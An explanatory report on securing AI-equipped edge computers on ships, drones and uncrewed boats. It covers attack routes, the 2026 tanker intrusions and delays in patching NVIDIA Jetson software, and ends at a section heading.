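# Cybersecurity of AI-equipped devices on ships, drones and other remote platforms

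## What are these devices, and what makes them hard to protect?

An edge device is a computer that processes sensor data on the platform instead of sending it to a data centre. Ships, uncrewed boats and drones now carry edge devices that run AI models, most often neural networks that find vessels, people or obstacles in camera images. A common choice is NVIDIA's Jetson, a family of small modules that put an ordinary processor and a graphics processor on one board. *High-Resolution Water Sampling via a Solar-Powered Autonomous Surface Vehicle* (Mamani, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a boat in Bolivia whose Jetson measures about 10 by 8 by 3 centimetres and draws at most 15 watts.

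These devices compute on board mainly because of the constraints of the radio link. Saildrone, a Californian maker of uncrewed boats, runs most of its machine learning at sea on Jetson modules because satellite bandwidth is limited and high-resolution images are costly to send, according to NVIDIA.

Such boats are in regular government service. Seapower (2026) reported in February that a Saildrone Surveyor had begun mapping 13,000 square nautical miles of seabed off the Mariana Islands in the Pacific. The survey is for NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, which also lists a project that sends uncrewed boats into Atlantic hurricanes in the 2025, 2026 and 2027 seasons.

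The security problem is that the computer takes in radio signals and images from the outside world and may also connect to operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that move physical machinery such as engines, rudders and valves.

### From the sensor to the rudder

*NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete processing chain for a ship. Its data comes from a radar, a gyrocompass, a camera, a GNSS receiver and an AIS receiver. GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation systems such as GPS, and AIS is the Automatic Identification System, which ships use to broadcast their identity, position and course. A small Linux computer decodes everything except the video and passes it on once a second. The video goes through a network switch to a larger computer with a graphics card, where a neural network draws a box around each vessel in one frame per second.

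After that the mathematics is older. To decide whether an AIS report and a radar echo belong to the same ship, the software takes the differences in latitude, longitude, speed and course, divides each by its standard deviation σ, and adds the squares:

D² = (Δlat/σ_lat)² + (Δlon/σ_lon)² + (Δspeed/σ_speed)² + (Δcourse/σ_course)²

Pairs with a D at or below a set threshold become candidates, and an assignment algorithm picks the combination with the smallest total D. A second step uses bearing and distance to match the result to the boxes in the camera image. This process, called sensor fusion, combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is around the platform. The software then calculates how close each ship will come and how soon, and marks the dangerous ones in orange on a monitor, but the crew steers the ship.

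The neural network handles only one step in this chain, so an attacker may be able to put a false picture on the bridge without fooling it. When only AIS or only radar reports a ship, the fusion step outputs that single track unchanged. The chain also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Liu and colleagues found that it matched camera boxes to fused tracks with 96.5% accuracy in open water but 74.9% in narrow channels, mostly in good visibility. A navigator who sees that many mismatches in normal operation will not treat the next one as a sign of an attack.

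On the Bolivian boat the path runs all the way to the propellers. The Jetson combines camera, laser scanner, GNSS and motion sensors, plans a route and publishes two numbers, a forward speed v and a turn rate ω. Two microcontrollers convert these into speeds for the left and right thrusters, which sit a distance B apart:

left = v − ωB/2, right = v + ωB/2

The conversion works the same way for a bad command. The software or a remote operator can trigger an emergency stop, but no person approves each turn. This boat's obstacle check compares the camera's depth reading with a fixed distance threshold and uses no neural network. The exposure comes from the computer's place in the chain, whatever kind of program it runs.

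Drones usually split the work between a flight controller and a second computer that runs the AI. In *Fly0* (2026), the flight controller keeps the aircraft stable while a Jetson processes the sensor data and generates the trajectory. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026), a software framework for drones, uses a similar split, in which the Jetson runs the vision model, computes control actions and sends them through the autopilot's interface. If the Jetson freezes, the flight controller keeps running. The split helps much less against an intruder who controls the Jetson, because the flight controller will keep the drone stable on a bad trajectory too.

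*Onboard Vision and MPC Navigation for Underwater Robots* (2026) describes a robot in which one Ethernet switch joins the Jetson, the autopilot and the connection to the outside. The robot can run its autonomy software without any outside computer, but it keeps the external connection for monitoring, recording and position measurements. With this wiring, any barrier between the outside connection and the autopilot has to come from configuration.

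*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) reports that real vessels use AI more for situational awareness (detecting and tracking what is nearby, and advising a person) than for any other part of autonomy, including steering. For now, a deceived model is therefore more likely to give bad advice than to steer a vessel wrongly. Bad advice can be hard to catch when the person receiving it is in an operations centre on shore and sees the water only through the boat's own sensors.

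### The layout of an autonomous ship

For full-size ships the most detailed map comes from iTrust (2023), the cybersecurity research centre of the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Li, Yousaf and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Cyber Risk Management in Autonomous Shipping*, published a shorter, peer-reviewed version. The guidelines divide the ship into four blocks:

- a shore control centre, where people monitor the ship and can take over;
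- a communication system, with satellite links on the open sea and mobile networks, Wi-Fi and VHF radio near land;
- an autonomous ship controller, which runs the engine, anchoring and mooring, stability and cargo systems;
- an autonomous navigation system, which fuses the sensors, plans the route, avoids collisions and interprets the weather.

The kind of AI edge device described above belongs in the fourth block and sends its output to the third. iTrust classifies all four blocks as OT, including the control centre on land, because a failure in any of them can move the ship.

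The layout combines material from research projects and papers, and iTrust acknowledges that researchers do not agree on which systems an autonomous ship should have. The layout is meant for the third of four degrees of autonomy defined by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency. At degree one, a crewed ship has automated decision support. At degree two, the ship is controlled remotely but still has seafarers aboard. At degree three, it is controlled remotely with nobody aboard. At degree four, the ship's own system makes the decisions.

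The guidelines give conflicting descriptions of degree-three ships. They describe such a ship as one that calls for human help when it meets a situation beyond its scope, but a few lines later they say that these systems cannot judge their own competence, so operators have to watch for trouble themselves. It is safer to plan around the second description, because a navigation system given false data may have no internal sign that anything is wrong.

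### Four platforms compared

| Platform | Who is aboard | How it connects | Who can touch the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ship with an AI lookout | Seafarers, seldom a computer specialist | Satellite; mobile networks near land | Crew, contractors, port workers, charterers |
| Uncrewed surface vessel | Nobody | Satellite; short-range radio near shore | The owner's staff in port; anyone who comes alongside at sea |
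| Drone | Nobody | Radio or mobile link to an operator | The operator between flights; whoever finds it after a crash |
| Unattended camera or sensor station | Nobody | Mobile, low-power radio or satellite | Any passer-by; a technician on occasional visits |

The crewed ship has the best safeguard of the four because a person on board can look out of the window. An AI lookout supplements the human watch. NVIDIA's *SEA.AI Navigates the Future With AI at the Helm* describes one such product, which shows its detections on the ship's ordinary displays. The vendor claims a range of 700 metres for a person in the water and 7,500 metres for a motorboat.

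A small drone returns after each flight, so its owner can inspect and update it often. A fixed station may go months without a visit, but it does not steer anything, so tampering with it can corrupt data or interrupt monitoring but does not directly cause a collision. An uncrewed vessel is the worst case of the three because it is away for long periods, has nobody aboard to notice tampering, and carries a computer that may control the rudder.

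The running example is an uncrewed survey boat with a Jetson-class computer, a camera, radar, AIS, a GNSS receiver and a satellite link. The computer detects and tracks other vessels and sends course changes to the autopilot. A pilot on shore sets the waypoints and can override the computer. A technician can open the hatch only when the boat is in port, which happens every six weeks.

The boat is invented, but similar boats exist. Saildrone's pilots also set waypoints and can change course remotely, and one of its boats completed a 370-day voyage, according to NVIDIA. Saildrone's *Maritime Domain Awareness* lists a US Coast Guard trial in which six boats spent 39 days, or nearly six weeks, at sea.

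### Three routes of attack

iTrust names about forty threats across its four blocks, and explains that the list mixes scenarios, weaknesses and techniques because the names come from different places. It gets simpler if one asks how the attacker reaches the device. There are three routes: the network, the signals that the sensors receive, and physical access.

To attack over a network, an attacker needs either a stolen password or a weakness in a device that can be reached remotely. iTrust's examples include outdated software in the satellite terminal, deceptive emails to staff at the shore control centre, and malicious updates to firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a device, here including the boot loader and the vendor's operating-system image). The attacker needs skill and patience but can be on another continent. Network attacks differ from other routes because a method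 that works on one survey boat probably works on every boat in the fleet with the same software.

Attacks through a device's signals or sensors need no password or software flaw. Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver or sensor accepts as real, such as a counterfeit satellite signal that shifts the boat's computed position. An adversarial input is an image or signal altered so that an AI model misreads it, and a printed or attached one is called an adversarial patch. The attacker has to get a transmitter within range or an object into the camera's view, so the attack is limited to a particular location. The expertise required varies widely. iTrust rates jamming of satellite navigation (GNSS) as needing very little, while spoofing requires a signal that the receiver will accept as real. Since the attack need not change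 any software, a later inspection of the computer may find nothing wrong.

Physical access requires an attacker to be at the device, but it lets them do more than any other kind of access. They can plug in an infected USB stick, swap a part or remove the storage. The main defence is secure boot, a start-up process in which each stage checks the digital signature of the next before running it. The checks begin from a root of trust, meaning hardware and a key that cannot change. Two additions are important for remote platforms. Anti-rollback uses a protected version counter to stop the device from accepting an older, vulnerable release, and remote attestation has the device send a distant party a signed report of what software it started.

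Attackers can also combine physical and network access. An intruder who is aboard for ten minutes may leave something behind that gives them network access for months. A supply-chain attack can use either route. A compromised update arrives over the network, while altering a part in the factory is a form of physical access that occurs before the owner takes delivery.

### What distance changes

The plainest difference from an office computer is that these devices can be captured. On 1 September 2022 an Iranian warship seized two Saildrone Explorers in the Red Sea and returned them the next day, according to the U.S. Navy (2022). The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) says they were held for 18 hours and that their cameras were missing afterwards, though a US official could not say whether Iran had removed them. Eighteen hours is ample time to open a housing and copy a drive, but the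 missing cameras do not show whether anyone did so. The two accounts differ on an incident in the Gulf days earlier, which the Navy calls an unsuccessful attempt and USIP records as a seizure that lasted four hours.

Low-bandwidth links favour the attacker because they can carry a harmful command more easily than a repair. A command to change course is only a few bytes, but a full operating-system image can run to gigabytes, which is slow and expensive to send over satellite and not feasible over the low-rate radio that Mamani and colleagues use for supervision.

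These devices also have no technician on site. Nordmark (2026), in *You Can't Secure a Ship Like a Laptop*, argues that ordinary security practice assumes somebody can respond to an alarm, which nobody can do at sea. When a device stops communicating, he notes, it is hard to tell whether an attacker has compromised it, a thief has taken it or the link has dropped. Nordmark co-founded ZEDEDA, which sells software for managing edge devices, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. The survey boat example still supports it. A pilot who sees odd behaviour can request a status report from the Jetson, but that report comes from the device that may be compromised.

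Absence also lengthens the patch gap, the time between the public release of a fix and its installation on a device. If only a technician in port can install updates, a fix released the day after the survey boat sails won't be installed for almost six weeks. For fixes released at random times, the average delay is three weeks, assuming the technician installs each one at the first opportunity. Cargo ships commonly work for two decades or more, and makers rarely support a computer module for that long, so fixes usually stop being released while the ship is still in service.

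Safety approval slows patching even where the link and the technician are available. Nordmark recalls Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that came to light in 2021. Organisations with certified systems could patch at once and risk falling out of compliance, or leave the flaw in place to keep their certification. AI devices call for further caution because an update can alter their behaviour without touching the model. The tests in *aerial-autonomy-stack* check that the vision model still runs fast enough when the Jetson is hot, because heat can make the processor slow itself down in flight. A security fix that uses a little more computing time could make the survey boat respond too slowly on a warm afternoon, so its owner would have good reason to repeat the collision-avoidance trials before sending it out again.

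## Which intrusions into ships' systems have been confirmed?

US investigators found malicious activity on the computers of an oil tanker they boarded in August 2026, and a senior Coast Guard officer has said so on the record. Press reports describe much more extensive intrusions on this ship and others, in some cases reaching systems in the engine room, but these reports rely on unnamed officials, crew members and Iranian state media.

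### The VL Prosperity

The tanker is the VL Prosperity, which is 333 metres long, flies the Liberian flag and can carry about 2.3 million barrels of crude. It left Egypt's Sidi Kerir terminal on 1 August for Galveston, Texas. According to CBS News' *Coast Guard and FBI boarded 2 energy tankers due to cyberattacks*, US officials say the ship slowed near the Strait of Gibraltar at about the time of the attack, then continued across the Atlantic.

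The first public account came from Iran, which was at war with the United States. On 20 August the Mehr news agency reported that hackers had struck the ship in the strait on 7 August and cut its communications for 30 hours. The next day a team from the Coast Guard and the FBI boarded the ship and stayed four days. The team could board a foreign ship because it was heading for a US port. The Coast Guard has not named the vessel, but the manager of the VL Prosperity has confirmed the inspection and says the authorities cleared the ship for normal operations, according to the Gibraltar Chronicle's *US investigates alleged cyberattacks on tankers in Strait of Gibraltar*.

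Greig (2026), in *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’*, quotes a Coast Guard statement that there were indications of a compromised network but no reports of operational disruption, danger to the crew or environmental harm. Rear Admiral Amy Grable, who commands Coast Guard Cyber Command, later told CBS News that the boarding team had found malicious activity. When it boarded, the team found no evidence that the ship had become unsafe to navigate.

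That finding describes the ship two weeks after the date Mehr gives for the attack. An engine tampered with on 7 August could be running normally by 21 August, so the inspection does not settle what happened off Gibraltar. Bloomberg's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026) reports that the ship had lost communications before the boarding. Either the Coast Guard does not count that as an operational disruption or nobody had reported it as one.

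The second account is Bloomberg's article of 5 October, in which unnamed US officials said that investigators had found evidence of temporary access to the propulsion system. Bloomberg could not establish how long the access lasted or what the intruders could have controlled. "Access" could mean anything from reading engine temperatures on a screen to changing the engine's speed. Bloomberg also places the breach as the ship approached Texas, across the Atlantic from Gibraltar. This may be loose wording, but if it is accurate, the intruders either kept their access during the crossing or regained it later.

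The Iranian account is the most dramatic of the three and has the least evidence to support it. Mehr cited an unnamed crew member who said that the attackers had reduced the flow of engine coolant, raised the engine speed and interfered with the fuel and lubricating-oil systems. Iranian state media also claimed that hackers had taken control of propulsion, navigation and cargo systems, according to CBS News' *Coast Guard, FBI boarded Texas-bound commercial oil tanker to investigate cyberattack*. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told CBS News that the published details were very realistic for a ship of this kind, but a marine engineer could write a realistic account of an attack that never happened. Quinton DuBose, a former Coast Guard cyber official, cautioned that actors linked to Iran are quick to exaggerate their abilities.

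Still, Mehr's source probably knew something about the incident, because Mehr published before any US announcement and Bloomberg later also reported that the ship lost communications. The source could have been a sailor or one of the attackers.

The Maritime Executive's *The VL Prosperity Breach* says that claims of direct access to propulsion come only from Iranian state media. Officials cited by Bloomberg have since also reported the access, but not the alleged manipulation of coolant and engine speed, which no US official has publicly supported.

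### Two gas carriers

On 24 August another team boarded a second ship in the Gulf of Mexico. Press reports identify it as the Kohaku, a 227-metre tanker carrying liquefied petroleum gas to Texas. The FBI and the Coast Guard confirmed both operations to Holt for *When the Hacker Comes Aboard* and said there were indications that both ships' networks had been compromised. The official record goes no further on the Kohaku. Grable's remark about malicious activity concerned the first ship, and investigators had not determined whether the two cases were connected.

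The fact that both tankers had passed through the Strait of Gibraltar is weak evidence, although some of the coverage treats it as a clue. About 300 vessels use the strait every day, according to the Gibraltar Chronicle, and any ship sailing from the Mediterranean to Texas has to go that way. Someone breaking in over the internet also doesn't need to be near the ship.

The evidence for the third case is weaker. In September, Bloomberg's *Another Tanker Suffers Failure as Crew Suspect Cyber Attack* (2026) described a systems failure on a liquefied natural gas carrier bound from the United States to Europe. The crew had reported the failure as a suspected attack. Later reports name the ship as the Vivit Africa. According to the fullest account, Mondaq's *Recent Cyber Incidents Underscore The Need For Maritime Cybersecurity Compliance*, the crew lost access to some control systems as the ship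 neared the Adriatic. The ship lay idle off Italy, abandoned its planned call at a terminal near Rovigo and turned back towards Spain.

Crew members alleged that attackers had reached the controls for tank pressure and for boil-off gas, the vapour that evaporates from the cargo and that the ship must burn or otherwise manage. If so, the tanks could have been at risk of rupture. The Italian coast guard, however, recorded that the master had reported a malfunction in the cargo monitoring systems that needed a company technician. The cause could not be determined. A faulty sensor or a bad software update could produce the same symptoms, so the intrusion remains unconfirmed.

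### The way in, and who used it

The most likely entry point is a firewall. FortiGate firewalls, made by the US company Fortinet, filter traffic between a private network and the internet and let staff log in from outside through an encrypted connection, a VPN. On 4 September, the U.S. Coast Guard and FBI warned the industry in *Fortinet FortiGate Vulnerabilities* (2026) that they had observed "nation-state threat actors" exploiting weaknesses in FortiGate devices on vessels and in port facilities. The alert does not name the ships or states involved.

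NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties to as many as 50* (2026) reported the link to the tankers in late November. An unnamed US official said hackers had used known FortiGate vulnerabilities to enter ships' IT systems (the ordinary office computers) and then moved to OT. The official said the hackers "could have impacted" propulsion, steering, navigation and cargo management, but gave no example of them doing so. This agrees with Bloomberg's report of access to a propulsion system, but it may not be independent confirmation, because the officials in both reports could be drawing on the same investigation.

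The two government accounts differ on how attackers got in, which affects the remedy. The official in NPR's report says they used a software flaw. According to the September alert, attackers entered with guessed or stolen passwords, then used software flaws to move through the network, gain higher privileges and stay there. The alert cites an estimate that the login details for 74,000 Fortinet devices had leaked. The security company Cydome counted more than 86,000 working logins and found over 250 maritime and energy organisations in the data, including satellite communications providers, according to HSToday's *Cydome Reports Credential Leak Poses Risks to Maritime and Energy Critical Infrastructure*.

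If the attackers used stolen passwords, patching alone would not have kept them out. Riviera (2026) reports that many organisations had updated their Fortinet software without fully replacing the old passwords, so attackers could recover valid logins and try them on devices that already had the fix. A shipowner in that position could see that the firewall's software was up to date and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the ship was safe.

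Nobody has publicly established who the attackers were. NPR's sources suspect Iran. But a Trump administration official said no evidence established that Iran was responsible and described four of the incidents as relatively minor, according to TechRadar's *Cyberattacks against tankers are on the rise*. IBTimes UK's *Iran Suspected of Hacking 50 Oil and Gas Ships* cites a Wall Street Journal report that investigators are also looking at Russia.

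The threatening messages are weak evidence of who was behind the break-in. The captain of the VL Prosperity received a ransom note containing the phrase "planned execution", other ships received bomb threats, and some of the messages were allegedly in Farsi. A message on a Russian-language Telegram channel accused the VL Prosperity of supporting American and Israeli interests. Investigators have not established who wrote the ransom note or whether its writers were involved in the break-in. Anyone who had read Mehr's story could have sent a threat in any language.

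### How many ships?

The published totals for 2026 run from two to fifty, mostly because they count different things.

| Reported | Ships | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August events | 2 | Ships boarded by the Coast Guard and FBI | Holt |
| By September | Nearly 20 | Ships that US agencies were tracking for cyber threats | Bloomberg |
| November | At least 4 | Ships that Coast Guard teams had helped in recent weeks | TechRadar |
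| November | Up to 50 | Ships that US intelligence suggests were compromised | NPR |

These figures cannot be added together. The two boarded tankers are presumably among the 20 and the 50, but the authorities have published no list, and it is unclear whether the four include the two from August. The rise from 20 to 50 could reflect new attacks or older ones that investigators found once they knew what to look for. NPR's official would not say how the government knows the extent of the breaches. If the estimate relies on the leaked passwords, some of the 50 may be ships that an intruder could have entered but that show no sign of intrusion. Public reports describe one ship with an on-the-record finding of malicious activity, a second with official indications of compromise, and a few dozen suspected cases.

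Industry-wide counts are much larger. Cyprus Mail's *Maritime cyberattacks doubled in 2025, report finds* (2026) reports that CYTUR, which sells maritime cybersecurity, recorded 408 incidents in 2024 and 828 in 2025 on its own monitoring platform. Most were ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays), malware infections or floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline.

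A count like this can show which kinds of attack a vendor sees most often, and it can suggest a trend if the vendor watched the same organisations in the same way in both years. A vendor that gains customers or adds sources will record more incidents even if attackers do nothing new. The count does not show how many ships intruders entered, because a flood of traffic against a company website and a break-in to an engine control system may each count as one incident. It also does not give a rate, because there is no figure for how many ships and companies were under observation. CYTUR also reports that attacks increasingly reach propulsion controls, ballast systems and electronic charts, but the total of 828 does not separate those attacks from the rest.

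The US Coast Guard's figure for 2025 is 42, about a twentieth of CYTUR's, and sources disagree about what it counts. Holt describes it as 42 reported cyber incidents in the US marine transport system, up from 36. Sivesind (2026), in *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report*, describes it as 42 operations by the Coast Guard's cyber protection teams. Sivesind's reading fits better with what Grable told CBS News, that the teams had carried out roughly 40 to 50 missions in a year. If Sivesind is right, the number mostly reflects how many teams the Coast Guard can send out.

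### Attacks through suppliers

An attacker can reach many ships at once through a company that serves them. In August 2025 Lab Dookhtegan, an anonymous group opposed to the Iranian government, attacked Iranian tankers and cargo ships through Fanava, which provides their satellite links. The attackers overwrote the storage in the ships' modems. Restarting the modems could not repair them, so the owners had to replace the equipment, much as in the 2022 attack on the KA-SAT satellite network.

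Most of the public detail, including the number of ships, comes from the attackers. Lab Dookhtegan claimed 116 ships in a March wave and 64 in August. Some ships may have lost their links both times, so the claims cover between 116 and 180 different ships. According to Cyprus Mail, CYTUR's white paper describes a 2025 case in which two waves of attacks paralysed communications on more than 100 ships. This is very probably the same campaign, so it should not be counted twice.

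This would be a serious problem for the uncrewed survey boat even if nobody touched its AI computer. The Jetson would keep sending course changes, but the pilot on shore could neither see what it was doing nor override it. Any repair would also have to come over the satellite link, so the boat would have to rely, possibly for weeks, on whatever it had been programmed to do when the link fails.

Ransomware has also struck Furuno, a Japanese maker of radars and other bridge electronics. An attack on a manufacturer's office computers should not count as an intrusion into a ship without evidence that the attackers reached the manufacturer's products. However, CYTUR warns that disrupting an equipment maker can delay maintenance updates and safety-critical patches for fleets around the world. It would be more dangerous if an intruder took control of a vendor's update server and sent malicious code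 to every customer.

### No public case names an AI device

Public accounts of these incidents name firewalls, satellite modems and conventional ship systems, but none names an AI edge device as the entry point or the target. This omission is only weak evidence that AI hardware has escaped attack, because the accounts give little technical detail and the US authorities have not published a list of the equipment they examined. Still, the evidence does not support describing the VL Prosperity incident as an attack on AI. Nor is the 2025 grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia an example, because it followed satellite-navigation spoofing, which is a false signal rather than a break-in.

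The cases are more useful as evidence about the networks that AI devices join. Lee told CBS News that a ship can have only a single firewall between its satellite connection and a network shared by its navigation, propulsion, ballast and steering systems. An AI lookout on that network would be as exposed as the other systems, however well its maker had built it.

In February 2019, malware badly degraded the computers of a ship bound for New York and New Jersey, according to WorkBoat's *Coast Guard issues cybersecurity safety alert* (2019). A team led by the Coast Guard concluded that the ship's essential control systems were unaffected but had no effective security measures protecting them. The crew had known about the risk, and most of them avoided checking their bank accounts on the ship's network, but the crew still used it to update electronic charts and manage cargo data.

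In another case, CyberOwl, which monitors vessels' networks, found remote-access malware on a container ship's business computers, then noticed that somebody had mistakenly connected a cargo system to the same network. CyberOwl's chief executive, Russell Kempley, told Holt that there was no evidence that the attacker meant to target the cargo system, and that the malware would still have had to get past several barriers to cause physical harm. He said remote-access malware is common, but it less often has a credible path to OT. An AI device connected to both the business network and OT could easily create such a path.

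DuBose doubts that a hacker could simply take control of a supertanker, because a ship has too many complicated systems to master. He thinks an attacker could more realistically disrupt one or two of them until the ship became unsafe. Complexity protects the survey boat less, because an intruder who controlled its Jetson could steer it without understanding the rest of the boat.

The tankers also had people aboard. Svante Einarsson of the ship advisory firm DNV told Bloomberg that most vessels can fall back on other systems that let the crew carry on. Crews also helped to discover the intrusions. NPR reports that some suspected trouble when their email failed or they could not log in, and that in at least one case there was a long communications blackout. The survey boat has nobody aboard to notice email or login failures, so a blackout would be the only one of these signs left.

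## Why does software on remote platforms stay unpatched?

A security fix can take months to reach the survey boat's computer, even when nobody is careless, because it passes through several organisations. An open-source project or NVIDIA writes the fix, and NVIDIA builds it into its software image. A device maker adapts the image to its own board, an integrator tests it with the boat's autopilot and sensors, and an approval body may want to see the results. The boat then has to be in port before the fix can be installed.

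### One fix on its way to the boat

stack.watch's *NVIDIA Jetson* describes two flaws in the Jetson's software that NVIDIA covered in a bulletin on 14 October 2025. One was in NvMap, the driver code that allocates memory, and let a program already running on the device claim too much memory and halt the device. The other was in the software that starts the operating system.

Both flaws were in NVIDIA's code, so NVIDIA wrote the fixes. Much of the rest of a Jetson image comes from outside projects, including the Linux kernel and the Ubuntu operating system, and those projects have to fix their own code first. Ubuntu's *USN-8748-1* (2026), a September notice about a single kernel update for NVIDIA systems, lists fixes in at least 15 parts of the kernel. NVIDIA then has to adapt the relevant fixes to the older kernels that many Jetsons run.

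NVIDIA released the October fixes within days of the bulletin, but users reported camera faults after updating. NVIDIA's *JetPack releases with Security Fixes* advised anyone affected to return to the previous version, which restored the security flaws. Other users found that their AI programs could no longer get enough graphics memory. In NVIDIA's *"unable to allocate CUDA0 buffer" after Updating Ubuntu Packages*, an employee explained that the fix stopped programs from exhausting the memory but, as a side effect, limited how much they could use.

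NVIDIA fixed the memory problem in version 36.5, according to its *Jetson Linux Release Notes r36.5* (2026), dated February. For about four months, some owners had to choose between a patched device and one that could run their model. An owner who had trouble with the October update would reasonably test the next one for longer.

Next, the device maker may have to rebuild its drivers and produce its own image, because its board may have a different camera or connector from NVIDIA's developer kit. Some makers start from a community project, OE4T, which packages Jetson software for Yocto, a system for building custom versions of Linux. OE4T (2025) recorded support for version 36.4.4 on 10 August, 26 days after NVIDIA's July bulletin. A device maker that relies on OE4T starts its own work only after this delay.

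The integrator then has to test whether the boat still works. In its release notes, NVIDIA makes testing the customer's sole responsibility and warns that it does not necessarily test every parameter itself. It also says the products are not designed for uses where a failure could cause injury or property damage. These terms are common in legal notices, but they leave the integrator to prove that the boat can still avoid a collision after its computer is patched. If the boat has a safety certificate, the owner may also need approval from the issuing body. Nordmark described this conflict between patching and certification in the case of Log4Shell.

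The operator is responsible for the last step and has good reason to delay it. The February notes describe an earlier fault that randomly stopped some devices during start-up and required fully reinstalling the firmware. An operator who restarts the survey boat's Jetson at sea risks losing the use of it until the next port call, even if the satellite link could carry the update.

### What AI adds to the list

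A plain Linux computer that forwards radar data needs a kernel, some drivers and a few network programs. An AI device also needs graphics drivers, video decoders, software to run the model and often a container system. A container bundles a program with everything it needs and keeps it partly separate from the rest of the computer.

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the graphics processor. On 17 July, GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software flaws, published a flaw in the toolkit labelled CVE-2025-23266. An attacker could use it to run code with elevated permissions while a container was starting. The UAE Cyber Security Council listed version 1.17.8 as the fix.

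Seven months later, NVIDIA released JetPack 6.2.2, the software bundle that contains Jetson Linux 36.5. In the NVIDIA forum thread *JetPack 7.2 Q2 2026 Timeline*, a user whose device was going through a security assessment reported that the bundle still supplied toolkit version 1.16.2. The user expected to wait for JetPack 7.2 in the second quarter of 2026. So the latest bundle for a device can still include an older release of a component after a fix is public.

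The old version number does not prove that the device was exposed, because according to the UAE council's list, releases this old have the July flaw only in one operating mode, CDI. A scanner that checks version numbers may report the flaw on a device whose settings rule it out, and someone then has to spend time confirming that the device is not affected. But version 1.16.2 is also in the range of versions affected by an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-23359, for which GCVE records a working demonstration by April 2025.

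The programs that run the models need patches too. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) from May covers TensorRT, which makes trained models run faster on NVIDIA hardware. Triton Inference Server, which lets other programs send data to a model and get results back, received a fix in March, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Megatron LM) Products March 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026). An owner who had installed the March fix needed another by September, because the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) listed newer releases as vulnerable.

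Model files are a less obvious route for attackers. Some formats can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file, so opening an untrusted model can be as dangerous as opening an untrusted program. NVIDIA also patched its Model Optimizer, a tool for preparing models, in March 2026. Developers usually run such tools ashore, where an intruder could tamper with the next model before it goes to the whole fleet.

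An update can shift maintenance work to the owner. For licensing reasons, NVIDIA stopped preinstalling a set of video components on its desktop images with version 36.5. Programs that relied on them to read H.264, a common video format, failed until the user installed the components separately. The survey boat's integrator would have to notice the failure, install the components and keep checking them for security fixes.

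### CVE-2026-24148

CVE-2026-24148 may be the most serious recent Jetson flaw for a fleet owner. NVD, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, published it on 31 March 2026. Affected devices set up a resource with an insecure default when they start. An attacker could read encrypted data, alter data and partly disrupt devices that share the same machine ID.

A machine ID is a string that Linux uses to tell one installation from another. If a manufacturer copies one finished disk image onto a batch of computers, they can end up with the same ID. The public description gives little detail about the attack, but its mention of shared IDs suggests that an attacker could use what they learn from one boat against others with the same ID. An owner should also check whether the update changes the ID on boats already in service or only prevents the problem on new ones.

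NVIDIA had made a similar mistake in 2019. According to stack.watch's list, some older Jetsons kept the login keys from NVIDIA's sample system instead of generating unique ones.

Versions 35.6.4 and 36.5 fix CVE-2026-24148. The release notes for 36.5 are dated February, so owners could install it at least a month before the flaw became public. But they had little reason to hurry, because the notes mentioned only "security-related fixes". An attacker might have learned more about the flaw by comparing the old and new versions than owners could from the notes.

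NVIDIA rates the flaw's severity at 8.3 out of 10, while NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, rates it at 9.4. GCVE (2026) shows that the scores differ only because NVIDIA assumes the attacker already has basic access to the device, while NIST assumes no access. Both rate the flaw as open to attack over a network. In its assessment of 1 April, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not easily automate an attack.

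### Which version is "fully updated"?

NVIDIA maintains several release branches. Each has its own version numbers and supports different modules, so a fix for one flaw can have three or four version numbers.

| Branch | Modules | October 2025 fixes | CVE-2026-24148 | Flaw published September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (JetPack 5) | Xavier, Orin | 35.6.3 | 35.6.4 | 35.6.5 |
| 36 (JetPack 6) | Orin | 36.4.7 | 36.5 | 36.5.2 |
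| 38 (JetPack 7) | Thor | 38.2.2 | Not listed as affected | No fix at publication |
| 39 (JetPack 7.2) | Orin, Thor | Branch came later | Not listed as affected | 39.2.1 |

The last column comes from Kaiser's *Security Advisory*, which describes a way to defeat secure boot that he and colleagues at the security company ONEKEY found. When he published it on 3 September 2026, version 38.4.0 was vulnerable and 35.6.5 was not, so a higher version number did not mean a safer device.

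"Fully updated" can therefore mean the newest release on the device's current branch, the newest branch that supports the module, or a release with no known flaws. NVIDIA's *Jetson Linux Release Notes r39.2* list new support for the Orin, which can now run branch 35, 36 or 39. Moving to a new branch can change the kernel and AI libraries, so the integrator may have to repeat most of the boat's tests.

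The older Xavier modules do not have that choice because branch 36 dropped support for them, so they stay on JetPack 5 (OE4T, 2024). NVIDIA's *JetPack 5 upcoming End-of-Life notice* set its end of life for the third quarter of 2026, although an earlier roadmap in RidgeRun's *Versions and Support* had given the end of 2027. Manufacturers may keep selling products with JetPack 5, but NVIDIA will not supply further fixes. A Xavier running its newest available release could then still accumulate unfixed flaws every year.

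NVIDIA refers customers who need longer support to RidgeRun, a partner company. RidgeRun says it has one Xavier model running a kernel that is supported until 2031, but this offering is not open source. One forum user objected that NVIDIA's product lifecycle promised Xavier support until 2028. Anyone buying a module for a boat that may work for ten years or more ought to consider how long its software will be supported.

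Some customers also learn about fixes later than others. ONEKEY reported the flaw it had found to NVIDIA on 20 May. On 13 August, 85 days later, NVIDIA said it had a fix and would soon tell its partners, giving them time to act before the public announcement. NVIDIA refused to show ONEKEY the private advisory. Large device makers get a head start this way, but a small boatbuilder outside the partner group may have heard of the flaw only when ONEKEY published it.

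### A patch gap of 135 days
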